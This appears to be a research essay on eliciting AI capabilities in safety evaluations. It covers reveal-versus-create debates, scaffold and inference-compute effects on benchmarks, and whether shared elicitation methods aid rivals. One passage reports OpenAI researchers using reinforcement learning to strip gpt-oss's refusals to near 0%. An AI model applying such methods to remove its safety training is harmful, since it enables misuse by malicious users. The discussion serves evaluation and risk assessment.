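In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning creates abilities by making existing steps more reliable. If a problem takes five independent steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of the time. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the time. No individual step is new, but the model now sometimes solves a problem it almost never solved before.

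Researchers trained models only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then gave them chains of two to five operations. The success rate on a chain closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

Zhang and colleagues' results support the other side, though not completely. Reinforcement learning had raised their small model's success rate from 10% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the answers, but used the trained version's choice wherever the two preferred different next tokens. They made these substitutions at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain, so the original model could evidently write nearly all of a good solution. But when they kept the trained version's opening word and used the original model's preferred tokens at the later points of disagreement, the success rate was only 14.7%.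 Training had added something to those few choices that the original model did not have, or at least did not prefer.

Much of this disagreement comes from how many attempts each side allows. Wang and colleagues treat an ability as absent if a model never succeeds in a large sample, such as 128 attempts. A model with a 0.24% success rate has only about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, so testers would usually see no successes. In 1,000 attempts, the chance is about 91%. Under Li and Liu's definition, the same training therefore creates the ability for someone limited to 128 attempts but only elicits it for someone who can make 1,000.

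### Five changes and three criteria

Evaluators might try to judge whether a change revealed an ability or created it by how much data the change took, how well the gain transferred to new tasks, or how much the change cost compared with training the model. Little data, wide transfer and low cost would each suggest that the ability was already there. The table applies these criteria to five changes, ordered from most likely to reveal an existing ability to most likely to add a new one.

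| Change | Most likely origin of the ability | Verdict from amount of data | Verdict from transfer | Verdict from cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a refusal | Already in the model | Revealed | Revealed, if other refusals also fall away | Revealed |
| Adding a worked example to the prompt | In the model, unless the example supplies the method | Revealed | Depends on the result | Revealed |
| Fine-tuning on ten examples | Usually in the model | Revealed | Depends on the result | Revealed |
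| Fine-tuning on ten thousand examples | Possibly the training data | Created | Depends on the result | Revealed |
| Giving the model a search tool | Partly the tool and what it finds | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |

Cost doesn't show whether a change reveals an ability or creates one, because every change on the list is cheap compared with pre-training. Compute-equivalent gain doesn't show this either, because it measures the size of an improvement, which would be the same wherever the ability came from.

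The amount of data is a better test, but it can mislead whether there are many examples or few. Ten thousand examples may mostly repeat one another or drill a format the model already knew, while a single example may pick out one rule from a thousand candidates. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one worked example shows which kind of answer the evaluator wants. Counting bits with EDL corrects for repetition, but it doesn't account for a dictionary in the prompt or a search tool, which add information without training.

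Transfer is useful evidence that a model already had an ability when a narrow change has a wide effect. One demonstration of a coding solution cannot contain the answers to thousands of other coding problems, so a model that improves on all of them probably had most of the skill already. But new skills also transfer if they are general. Wang and colleagues' models applied their training on single steps to chains they had never seen, which the researchers regard as creating an ability. Similarly, a search tool may help with almost any question because it can look up almost anything.

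Whether adding the search tool changes the model depends on what counts as the model. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, notes that a researcher can define the model as the weights alone or as the whole deployed system. Under the first definition, a search result is one more input, and only fine-tuning produces a different model. The second includes the prompts, scaffold and tools, so adding search also produces a different model. Two rivals who build a search tool together could therefore accurately describe it as either a test condition or a product feature.

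Li and Liu's approach sorts the series better than any of the three criteria. An evaluator can give the unmodified model many attempts with a range of reasonable prompts and see whether it ever succeeds. Repeated successes, beyond what guessing would produce, are good evidence that the ability was accessible before the change, but as in any capability test, repeated failure is much weaker evidence that it wasn't.

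### What an attacker can use

Evaluators can reply that a risk assessment doesn't need to settle this question. UK AISI describes elicitation as a way to learn what skilled or malicious users might accomplish. If fine-tuning on ten thousand examples lets a model write working exploits, a group with the weights and the examples can use it to break into a hospital network, whether the training revealed the skill or created it.

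Whether a model already had an ability still affects how many people could get the model to use it. Donoway and colleagues point out that an actor with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden ability, while teaching a new one takes more information. But evaluators already compare their own effort with a likely attacker's, and they can do so without deciding whether the ability was there from the start.

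## How much elicitation work improves products

An evaluator and a product team measure improvement from different starting points. Suppose an evaluator's first agent scores 33% on a coding test and its improved agent scores 62%. If the model's developer already sells an agent that scores 62%, the evaluator's 29-point gain doesn't improve the developer's product.

The argument against joint elicitation research assumes that methods that elicit nearly all of a model's capability in an evaluation also improve products. This is true only if the methods improve on what developers already use. Several studies since 2023 offer evidence on whether they do.

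### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a mathematics test may represent more or less progress than ten points on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made such gains comparable by converting them into training compute. Their compute-equivalent gain takes four steps:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the technique.
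2. Measure the performance *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate *C*′, the compute a model would need to reach *p*\* without the technique.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = *C*′/*C*.

For example, suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 40% on a test, and 50% with a calculator. If a model without a calculator needs 5 × 10²⁴ operations to score 50%, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

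Davidson and colleagues worked from published results, without running experiments, and often could give only a lower bound on the gain from a technique. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The survey covers five kinds of technique, and the table gives one example of each.

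| Kind of technique | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Same |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffold | LATS, an agent that searches over possible solutions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
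| Choosing among answers | A trained verifier picks the best of 100 | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Same |

Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. The survey cites an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000. Some techniques cost less than 0.01%, which would be $5,000.

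These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that elicitation research is product research. Any company would want a twentyfold gain for half a million dollars, but a large compute-equivalent gain can come from a modest improvement. Suppose each doubling of training compute adds 5 points on one test and 2 points on another, and a technique adds 10 points on both. A user would see the same 10-point improvement on each test, but the technique is worth two doublings on the first, a fourfold gain, and five doublings on the second, a 32-fold gain.

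The largest gain in the survey came from OpenAI's InstructGPT method, which trains a model on human demonstrations and preferences. It improved instruction-following as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold would, but gave no gain on many other language tests. Extra pre-training does little to make a model follow instructions, so any method that does will score very high on this measure. OpenAI developed the method for its own customers, so it was plainly commercial work.

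The cost of each use matters more to a product team than to an evaluator. An evaluator with 500 questions can afford to pay 200 times the usual price for each answer, but a company with millions of users probably can't unless it charges users for the extra cost.

### What METR added to GPT-4

In 2024, METR measured how much the developer and the evaluator each contributed to an agent's performance. Its researchers assembled 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering hard science questions with a browser. They had not used any of these tasks to develop their agents.

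METR first tested the raw pre-trained version of GPT-4 in a simple scaffold that could run commands and Python code, and it succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% with the same scaffold. OpenAI's post-training therefore raised the success rate about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold.

METR then tried to improve on this by rewriting the prompts and adding tools for browsing, vision and editing files. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

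So OpenAI's product work supplied most of the elicitation, and a skilled evaluator may have added 8 points or nothing. METR's researchers had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which may exaggerate OpenAI's share. They could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and thought full access to the weights might have produced substantially better results. If the 8-point gain is real, it would also interest any product team.

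The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weight, while two hacking tasks and one machine-learning experiment made up 3%. METR warned that dangerous skills might be further from what OpenAI had already optimised, which would leave evaluators more room for easy improvements.

It was also easy to lower the model's performance. Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain toolkit, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

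### A forecast that elicitation would matter more

In early 2025, it still seemed that scaffolds would make a large difference. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for agents to fix. Their own simple scaffold scored about 33% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%. Other leaderboard scaffolds often built in knowledge of the test, such as separate prompts for finding the bug, writing test cases and trying again.

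The researchers forecast that in January 2026 an agent with low elicitation would score 54% and one with high elicitation would score 87%. For Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, they forecast 55% and 66%. They thought the gap there was smaller because people had put far less effort into eliciting hacking skills.

The low forecast for software was much too low. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) gives results for current models in one plain scaffold, a basic command-line loop that SWE-bench's maintainers say they do not tune for higher scores. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, and every model in the top ten scored at least 70%. Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.5 was 80.9%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. For this model, the developer's result was about 4 points above the plain one, while the forecasts were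 33 points apart.

The comparison isn't exact, because the two runs used different settings and Pimpale and colleagues had capped their agent at 50 messages. They also acknowledged that they had left out the growing use of inference compute. But the gap most likely narrowed because developers now train models to do things that once required instructions in a scaffold, such as writing a test before editing the code. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard in the same minimal scaffold.

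A survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), shows a similar pattern. In one scaffold, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the score on this benchmark from 49% to 73.2%. Three scaffolds running Opus 4 or 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. According to the survey, developers' own scaffolds outperform the best open-source ones by 2–4%.

### Commercial scaffolds and plain ones

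METR's February 2026 comparison of its general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex found no clear winner, which fits a wider pattern. Nikola Jurkovic, who ran the comparison for METR, checked some obvious explanations for this result. Claude Code might have needed more tokens than ReAct, so he raised Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, but its time horizon barely changed. He also read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did much worse, and corrected the scores where the grader had rejected right answers because of a stray space or line break.

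Some of the remaining failures were ordinary mistakes. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway. In other runs, it ran a script that used most of a limited number of queries without printing the results.

Both commercial scaffolds had much more elaborate prompts than METR's, and their developers had optimised them for their own models. Neither clearly beat the general scaffold METR compared it with, which suggests that evaluators can do without commercial scaffolds but also that they have little to offer developers in return. Anthropic would learn nothing from ReAct, which is simple enough to write in an afternoon. Triframe may have had a slight edge over Codex with GPT-5, but it calls the model many times for each action, and customers would have to pay for those calls.

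*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on a larger scale, running three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7%, and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation from one run to the next. For two of the models, the choice of scaffold changed the score by less than 2 points. The third, Inkling, scored 84.1% in one scaffold and 91.6% in another.

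Scores this close to 100% can't differ much between scaffolds, so the 0.3% probably understates what a scaffold can do on harder work. But on the 51 hardest tasks, the two stronger models solved about the same number with every scaffold.

Other comparisons found much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold for software tasks, and 34% in a general-purpose one. Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points on SWE-bench Verified when it ran in the scaffold of its developer, xAI. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, found that OpenAI's models scored higher in the company's Codex scaffold than in a plain terminal one, by 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for GPT-5. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in the plain scaffold, more than the 53.4% Anthropic had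 reported.

These results are compatible because a scaffold that suits a model badly can greatly lower its score, while replacing a decent scaffold with an excellent one often gains little. In the Grok and Codex cases, the better scaffold was the developer's own product. An evaluator who closes a 25-point gap by switching to Codex therefore improves the evaluation but not OpenAI's product. Similarly, scores rose significantly when the research group Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The upgrade did not change the models or anyone's product.

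Customers also care about cost and speed. In Dan and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another, with almost the same success rate. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, also found that the scaffold had a modest effect on quality but a substantial one on running time and cost. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites differences of up to 40 times in tokens per solved task. A method that halves the cost of an agent may be worth more to a company than one that adds 2 points to its score. Evaluators who only want the highest score have little reason to look for such savings, but if a joint project builds an efficient scaffold, every partner could benefit from them.

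### More compute and more attempts

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI measured how much evaluators could gain from simple uses of inference compute. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five main benchmarks and added earlier results from two sets of hacking tests. They gave the models larger token budgets, summarised old parts of a conversation when it became too long, and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

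Larger token budgets helped little on the software benchmarks, where the usual budgets are already large. Nearly doubling the budget for SWE-Bench Pro, to 30 million tokens, added 0.3 points. On TerminalBench, which tests work in a command line, raising the budget from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added 1.3 points. Scores rose by about 12 points each on FrontierMath, which tests advanced mathematics, with 10 times the usual budget, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge, with nearly 80 times the usual budget.

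Repeated submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. Like an attacker, a customer benefits from repeated attempts only if they can recognise a correct answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they did not. A customer who asks an expert question doesn't know the answer, so they can't provide that feedback.

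Even the smaller figure overstates the benefit, because the researchers gave a model credit if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers, so a programmer could expect to get most of the benefit.

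A developer would already know all of these techniques. Anthropic's own products summarise long conversations automatically and let customers choose how much effort a model makes. McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods to find a lower bound on what evaluators could elicit. The study is useful to a rival mainly for its published curves, which show where extra compute is worth buying.

### Which methods carry over to products

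How much a product team would gain from elicitation work depends on the type of work. The table below sorts the types by likely commercial use, assuming the team doesn't already have something as good.

| Elicitation work | Use in products | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General scaffolds | High | Customers buy agents built on them |
| Tool use | High | The same browser or command line serves ordinary work |
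| Context handling | High | Long tasks need it, whatever their purpose |
| Larger token budgets | Moderate | The customer has to pay for the extra compute |
| Repeated attempts with feedback | Varies | It works where software can check the answer |
| Repairs to an evaluator's test environment | Low | Customers do not use that environment |
| Removing refusals | Low | It leaves general ability about the same |
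| Fine-tuning on weapons-related tasks | Low | The specialised skill has few lawful buyers |
| Fine-tuning on hacking or AI research | High | Customers, or the developer itself, want the same skill |

General methods such as context handling can add a lot of value to a product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* advertises tools that manage a model's context, give it a memory and let it direct subagents, which together raised the model's score on a web-research test from 70.48% to 85.30%. An evaluator testing how well the model could research a pathogen would use the same tools as a consultant researching a market.

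Removing refusals, by contrast, does little for a model's general capabilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers tested what a malicious user could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company was about to publish. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, stayed about the same. A rival given this method would learn how to undo its own safety training. That might help customers with a legitimate reason to make sensitive requests, but it wouldn't make the model better at ordinary work such as accounting.

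OpenAI's researchers then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it with a web browser, which mixed elicitation with product improvement. Practice at finding and combining scientific papers would also help a drug company, but practice questions about making a pathogen more dangerous would not. Partners who wanted to keep product improvements out of a joint project could share the questions and each use their own browsing agent.

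Product work can also improve safety testing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even fine-tuning with the company's "field-leading training stack" did not bring the larger model to High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. The test was convincing because OpenAI used its best commercial training tools. The same result from an outside evaluator with weaker tools would have been much less convincing.

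If evaluators mostly borrow their methods from products, their own inventions are unlikely to give a rival much of an advantage. The commercial risk in joint research would come more from developers sharing their training tools or best scaffolds, which would be their most useful contributions but are also what competitors would like to have. Weaker models also seem to depend more on their scaffolds, so developers with weaker models would probably benefit more from a shared one.

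Evaluations can also produce advice that product teams would want. Dan and colleagues analysed 5,778 transcripts from their scaffold comparison and found that agents which ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. The link may not be causal, but a product team could easily try telling its agent to run tests after its last edit.

### Hacking and AI research

Hacking is a hard case because the dangerous skill is also commercially valuable. An agent that finds an unknown flaw in a browser can help a criminal break into computers or help the browser's maker fix the flaw. Both uses would need the same scaffold, training tasks and extra compute, at least until the agent starts to exploit the flaw. Even the ability to exploit flaws has commercial value, because companies hire security testers to show that an attack works.

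Elicitation may also have more room to improve performance on hacking than on ordinary software work. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on 71 hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. This is evidence about compute rather than better scaffolds or training, but it shows that testers had not yet reached the limit of what these models could do. METR's small gain on GPT-4 is weak evidence about hacking, since only two of its 195 tasks involved it. Evaluators from several companies working together could well find something that none of their product teams had.

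Gains from elicitation might even carry over more fully to an attacker than to a customer. In METR's *Notes* in March 2026, researchers reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Customers care whether code is readable and fits the rest of the project, so a rise in the benchmark score overstates the benefit to them. An attacker needs an exploit to work and may not care how it is written.

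A scaffold that helps a model design and run machine-learning experiments lets evaluators test whether AI could speed up its own development. It could also help each partner build its next model, and so improve all its later products, even if nobody sold the scaffold. The benefit could be large. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled what Anthropic's individual researchers could do.

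The claim that elicitation also improves products is therefore strongest for two of the dangers treated as most serious in safety frameworks, and much weaker for chemical and biological weapons, where a large part of the work has no lawful market.

### The dispute over "public competitive elicitation"

Some critics think evaluators shouldn't do this work at all. Gabriel Alfour, who has written about ways to prevent artificial superintelligence, made this argument in an online forum discussion of METR's work. He argued that evaluators who elicit badly miss important capabilities and create false confidence, while those who elicit well are doing "public competitive elicitation & amplification work". In his view, METR's work is bad by its own standards in either case.

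Alfour thinks models have many untapped abilities. He argued that coding products such as Cursor and Claude Code perform so well mainly because of their scaffolds, and that an hour of experimenting with prompts still improves results massively. To rule out a danger, an evaluator would have to be better at elicitation than today's AI engineers and those of the next two, five or ten years.

Others in the discussion replied that the evidence didn't show that scaffolds mattered that much. OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4 far more than METR's efforts had, and METR's agents had beaten several commercial ones of the time. If waiting six months for a better model improves performance more than months of work on a scaffold, an evaluator's scaffold can't speed up the competition much. They were less sure about messy tasks without a clear measure of success, such as running a small shop, because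 developers had put less effort into training models for such tasks.

Defenders of publication also argue that AI developers already know what their models can do, so published findings about agents' abilities mainly inform governments and the public, who need them to decide on precautions. They add that easy improvements to agents will be found sooner or later, and that finding them gradually is safer than finding them all at once when models are more powerful. But good results may attract more investment and show developers which weaknesses to fix.

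The measurements on coding agents support Alfour's opponents. They suggest that evaluators can elicit well without inventing anything, by using the developers' own products and a large budget. Alfour didn't consider this way out of his dilemma, which works only where a developer has already put effort into elicitation. It doesn't answer his point about the future, because a test with today's best product can't show what people could do with the same weights in three years. For published weights, which nobody can recall, an evaluator may have to try techniques that no product uses yet, and anyone who read about those techniques could then build a product that uses them.

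## Whether shared elicitation methods help lagging developers most

Rivals who share an elicitation method may not benefit from it equally. The claim that lagging developers would benefit most rests on three premises:

1. Leading developers already have good methods, so they learn little from a joint project.
2. A given method improves a weaker model more than a stronger one.
3. A lagging developer can adopt a shared method cheaply.

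If all three are true, the transfer could be large. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared public results on SWE-bench Verified. Scores differed by up to 19.4 points between scaffolds running the same model, and by 22.8 points between Claude models using the same scaffold. A developer with a poor scaffold might therefore gain about as much by borrowing a good one as by training a better model.

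### What leading developers already know

Leading developers probably have methods that others lack. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that leading developers can afford large research teams and increasingly keep their advances private. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

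That evidence is about training methods in general, and there is less on elicitation. A 2024 outside comparison of developers' published safety tests rated Meta's elicitation very poor. But it suggested that developers in general were using quite basic techniques in these tests, not powerful secret ones.

*Frontier Lag* measures how far the models tested in academic papers trail the frontier, not who lacks elicitation skill. Its September 2026 version covers 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, 4,766 of them in full text. The researchers compared the best model in each paper with the most capable model available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The median paper trailed by 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. Most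 papers did not give test dates, so the researchers usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

The audit shows that published claims about what "AI" can do often describe outdated models, and that papers leave out how researchers elicited the models' capabilities. Only 21% of the full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. But a professor who tests an old, cheap model may know how to get more out of a new one. The audit did not establish why researchers chose their models, or whether newer ones would have changed the results. It also covers academics rather than AI companies, so it can't show that lagging developers are worse at elicitation than leading ones.

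Lagging developers may be able to invent good methods themselves. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (a "harness" is a scaffold), Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models read records of an agent's work and then improve its scaffold. The gains produced by the best and worst models differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. On one benchmark, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B produced a larger gain than Claude Opus 4.6. Using a weak model was apparently only a small disadvantage in revising the agent's instructions, though a research team does much more than that.

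### Gains for weaker and stronger models

Several comparisons support the premise that weaker models gain more. In the results that Hu and colleagues collected, the OpenHands scaffold beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, scores for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a much wider spread than for Opus 4 and 4.5.

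In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. The best of these raised its scores above those of the full GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks. However, GPT-5.4 had no scaffold, so the result doesn't show which model would have gained more from one.

The pattern breaks down for the weakest models. Lin and colleagues measured how much six models gained on SWE-bench Verified from improved scaffolds:

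| Model | Success rate before | Largest gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 |

The weakest model had the most room to improve but gained much less than the two above it. Another benchmark helps explain why. Its scaffold offered written procedures that a model could load when needed. Qwen3-32B loaded one in only 25% of its runs and followed it in only 14% of those, compared with 96% and 76% for Opus 4.6.

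Some methods even make weak models perform worse. *Harness-Zero* (2026) tested a method in which a second copy of the model reviews the agent's steps and replaces those it thinks are wrong. Compared with a more conventional scaffold, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 1 point and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 4, but lowered the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's by 12. As reviewer, Qwen replaced two-thirds of the steps it checked, and on balance its changes made performance worse.

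Which models a scaffold helps also depends on the task. When Hu and colleagues asked agents to write whole programs from scratch, only the newest models consistently benefited from a complex scaffold. The same scaffold hardly helped the newest models fix bugs, perhaps because developers had trained them specifically for that task.

A shared elicitation method is likely to help a competent developer who is a generation behind more than a developer with a very weak model. On new, open-ended tasks, it may help the leader most.

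### The GAIA comparison

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) tested whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. GAIA is a set of tasks for a general assistant, which may have to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. The study used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, with three attempts at each. The five models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5, all with reasoning switched off.

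Each model ran in three scaffolds. One was ReAct, the simple loop that METR also uses. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, one role plans, another acts, and a third checks the answer and can send it back. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out in a fresh session.

Before collecting data, Starace predicted that the frontier models (Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5) would show smaller gaps between their best and worst scaffolds than the mid-tier models. On Level 1, this held for the Claude models, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so Opus, the strongest Claude model, was the most sensitive to its scaffold. A statistical test on both levels combined rejected the prediction. GPT-5.5 was an exception, with a Level 2 gap of 6 points.

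These figures leave out 314 attempts that a software fault in Anthropic's service spoiled. If those attempts count as failures, Opus's Level 2 gap falls to 14 points and Haiku's to 20.

A bad scaffold can widen the gap between a model's scores, so a large gap does not necessarily mean a large benefit. The table compares each model's ReAct score with its score in the better of the other two scaffolds.

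| Model | Level 1: ReAct | Level 1: better alternative | Level 2: ReAct | Level 2: better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 48% | 31% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 79% | 52% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83% | 84% | 56% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79% | 84% | 69% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 85% | 76% | 82% |

Haiku's 25-point gap on Level 1 came almost entirely from the planner-then-executor scaffold, which lowered its score to 23%. Switching from ReAct to a better scaffold raised Haiku's score by only 2 points.

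Starace offers two explanations for the Level 2 result. Scaffolds may matter more for capable models on tasks hard enough that a poor scaffold wastes their ability. Or Opus may have had little room to improve on the easier questions.

The tools could also explain much of it. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds both had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's Level 2 scores in those two were only about 1 point apart, so its 28-point gain over ReAct may come more from the tools than from the planning. Haiku's scores in the same two scaffolds, however, were 26 points apart.

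The study is good evidence against the simple rule that elicitation matters less as models improve. It is weaker evidence about lagging developers, because Haiku and Sonnet are cheaper models from a leading developer rather than the best models a lagging developer can make.

### The cost of adopting a method

Copying a good scaffold can take few resources. Hu and colleagues identified five components common to commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code and built simple versions of them. On the program-writing test, their scaffold raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 7.4 points, compared with 9.5 for Claude Code. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the gains were 6.2 and 7.6 points. An academic team thus achieved about four-fifths of Claude Code's gains without help from Anthropic. This supports the premise that adoption takes few resources, but it also means a lagging developer may not need a joint project to get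 these gains.

Finding out which parts work takes more effort. When Hu and colleagues added only the component that shortens the record of earlier work, both models' scores fell by 4 to 5 points. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of six open-source scaffolds in which one model's success rate varied by up to 44 points and the ranking of scaffolds changed from model to model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, found suggestive evidence that a scaffold's structure transfers between models better than the wording of its prompts. A lagging developer could probably reuse a shared tool directly but might have to rewrite its instructions.

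Some methods also need computing power that a lagging developer may not have. The reviewing method in *Harness-Zero* took 2.4 times as long per attempt as a minimal scaffold. Fine-tuning recipes can require many more chips, and a company that can't afford the training run gains little from knowing the recipe.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) conclude that algorithmic progress in pre-training has benefited developers with more compute more than smaller ones. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute.

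Elicitation methods may not follow the same pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that scaling up may have led developers to find algorithms that suit large scales. Lagging developers might find different algorithms if they looked for ones that work with few chips.

### How a leader can earn more from a smaller gain

Suppose two companies charge $1 for each task their agents complete successfully. The leader's customers submit 1 billion tasks a year, and the laggard's submit 100 million. A shared method raises the leader's success rate by 2 percentage points and the laggard's by 12.

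| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate before | 80% | 50% |
| Success rate after | 82% | 62% |
| Revenue before | $800 million | $50 million |
| Revenue after, if no customers switch | $820 million | $62 million |
| Revenue after, if 20 million tasks move to the laggard | $803.6 million | $74.4 million |

If no customers switch, the leader earns an extra $20 million and the laggard an extra $12 million. The laggard's success rate rises six times as much, but the leader has ten times as many tasks.

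The result changes if customers switch, which they may do because the laggard's product is now a closer substitute. If customers move 2% of the leader's tasks to the laggard, the leader gains only $3.6 million and the laggard gains $24.4 million. If they move more than about 2.4%, the leader's revenue falls below where it started. The leader's decision to share therefore depends much more on how many customers would switch than on which model improves more.

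The value of a performance gain also varies between markets. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* distinguishes an access effect, in which more developers can reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which the leader also moves ahead. Leaders may keep their advantage in fields such as securities trading or litigation, where a slight edge over an opponent brings a large reward. But once a product is good enough for its purpose, further improvement is worth little, and laggards can catch up.

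### Rivalry and free-riding

Customers would usually benefit from a smaller gap. In the example, the leader faces a greater risk of losing business once the laggard completes 62% of tasks instead of 50%, so it has more reason to cut prices or improve its product. Sharing may also keep a competitor in the market, because a laggard that might otherwise stop trying to build the best models could decide to continue. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites older economic models of races in which firms that fall behind can become discouraged.

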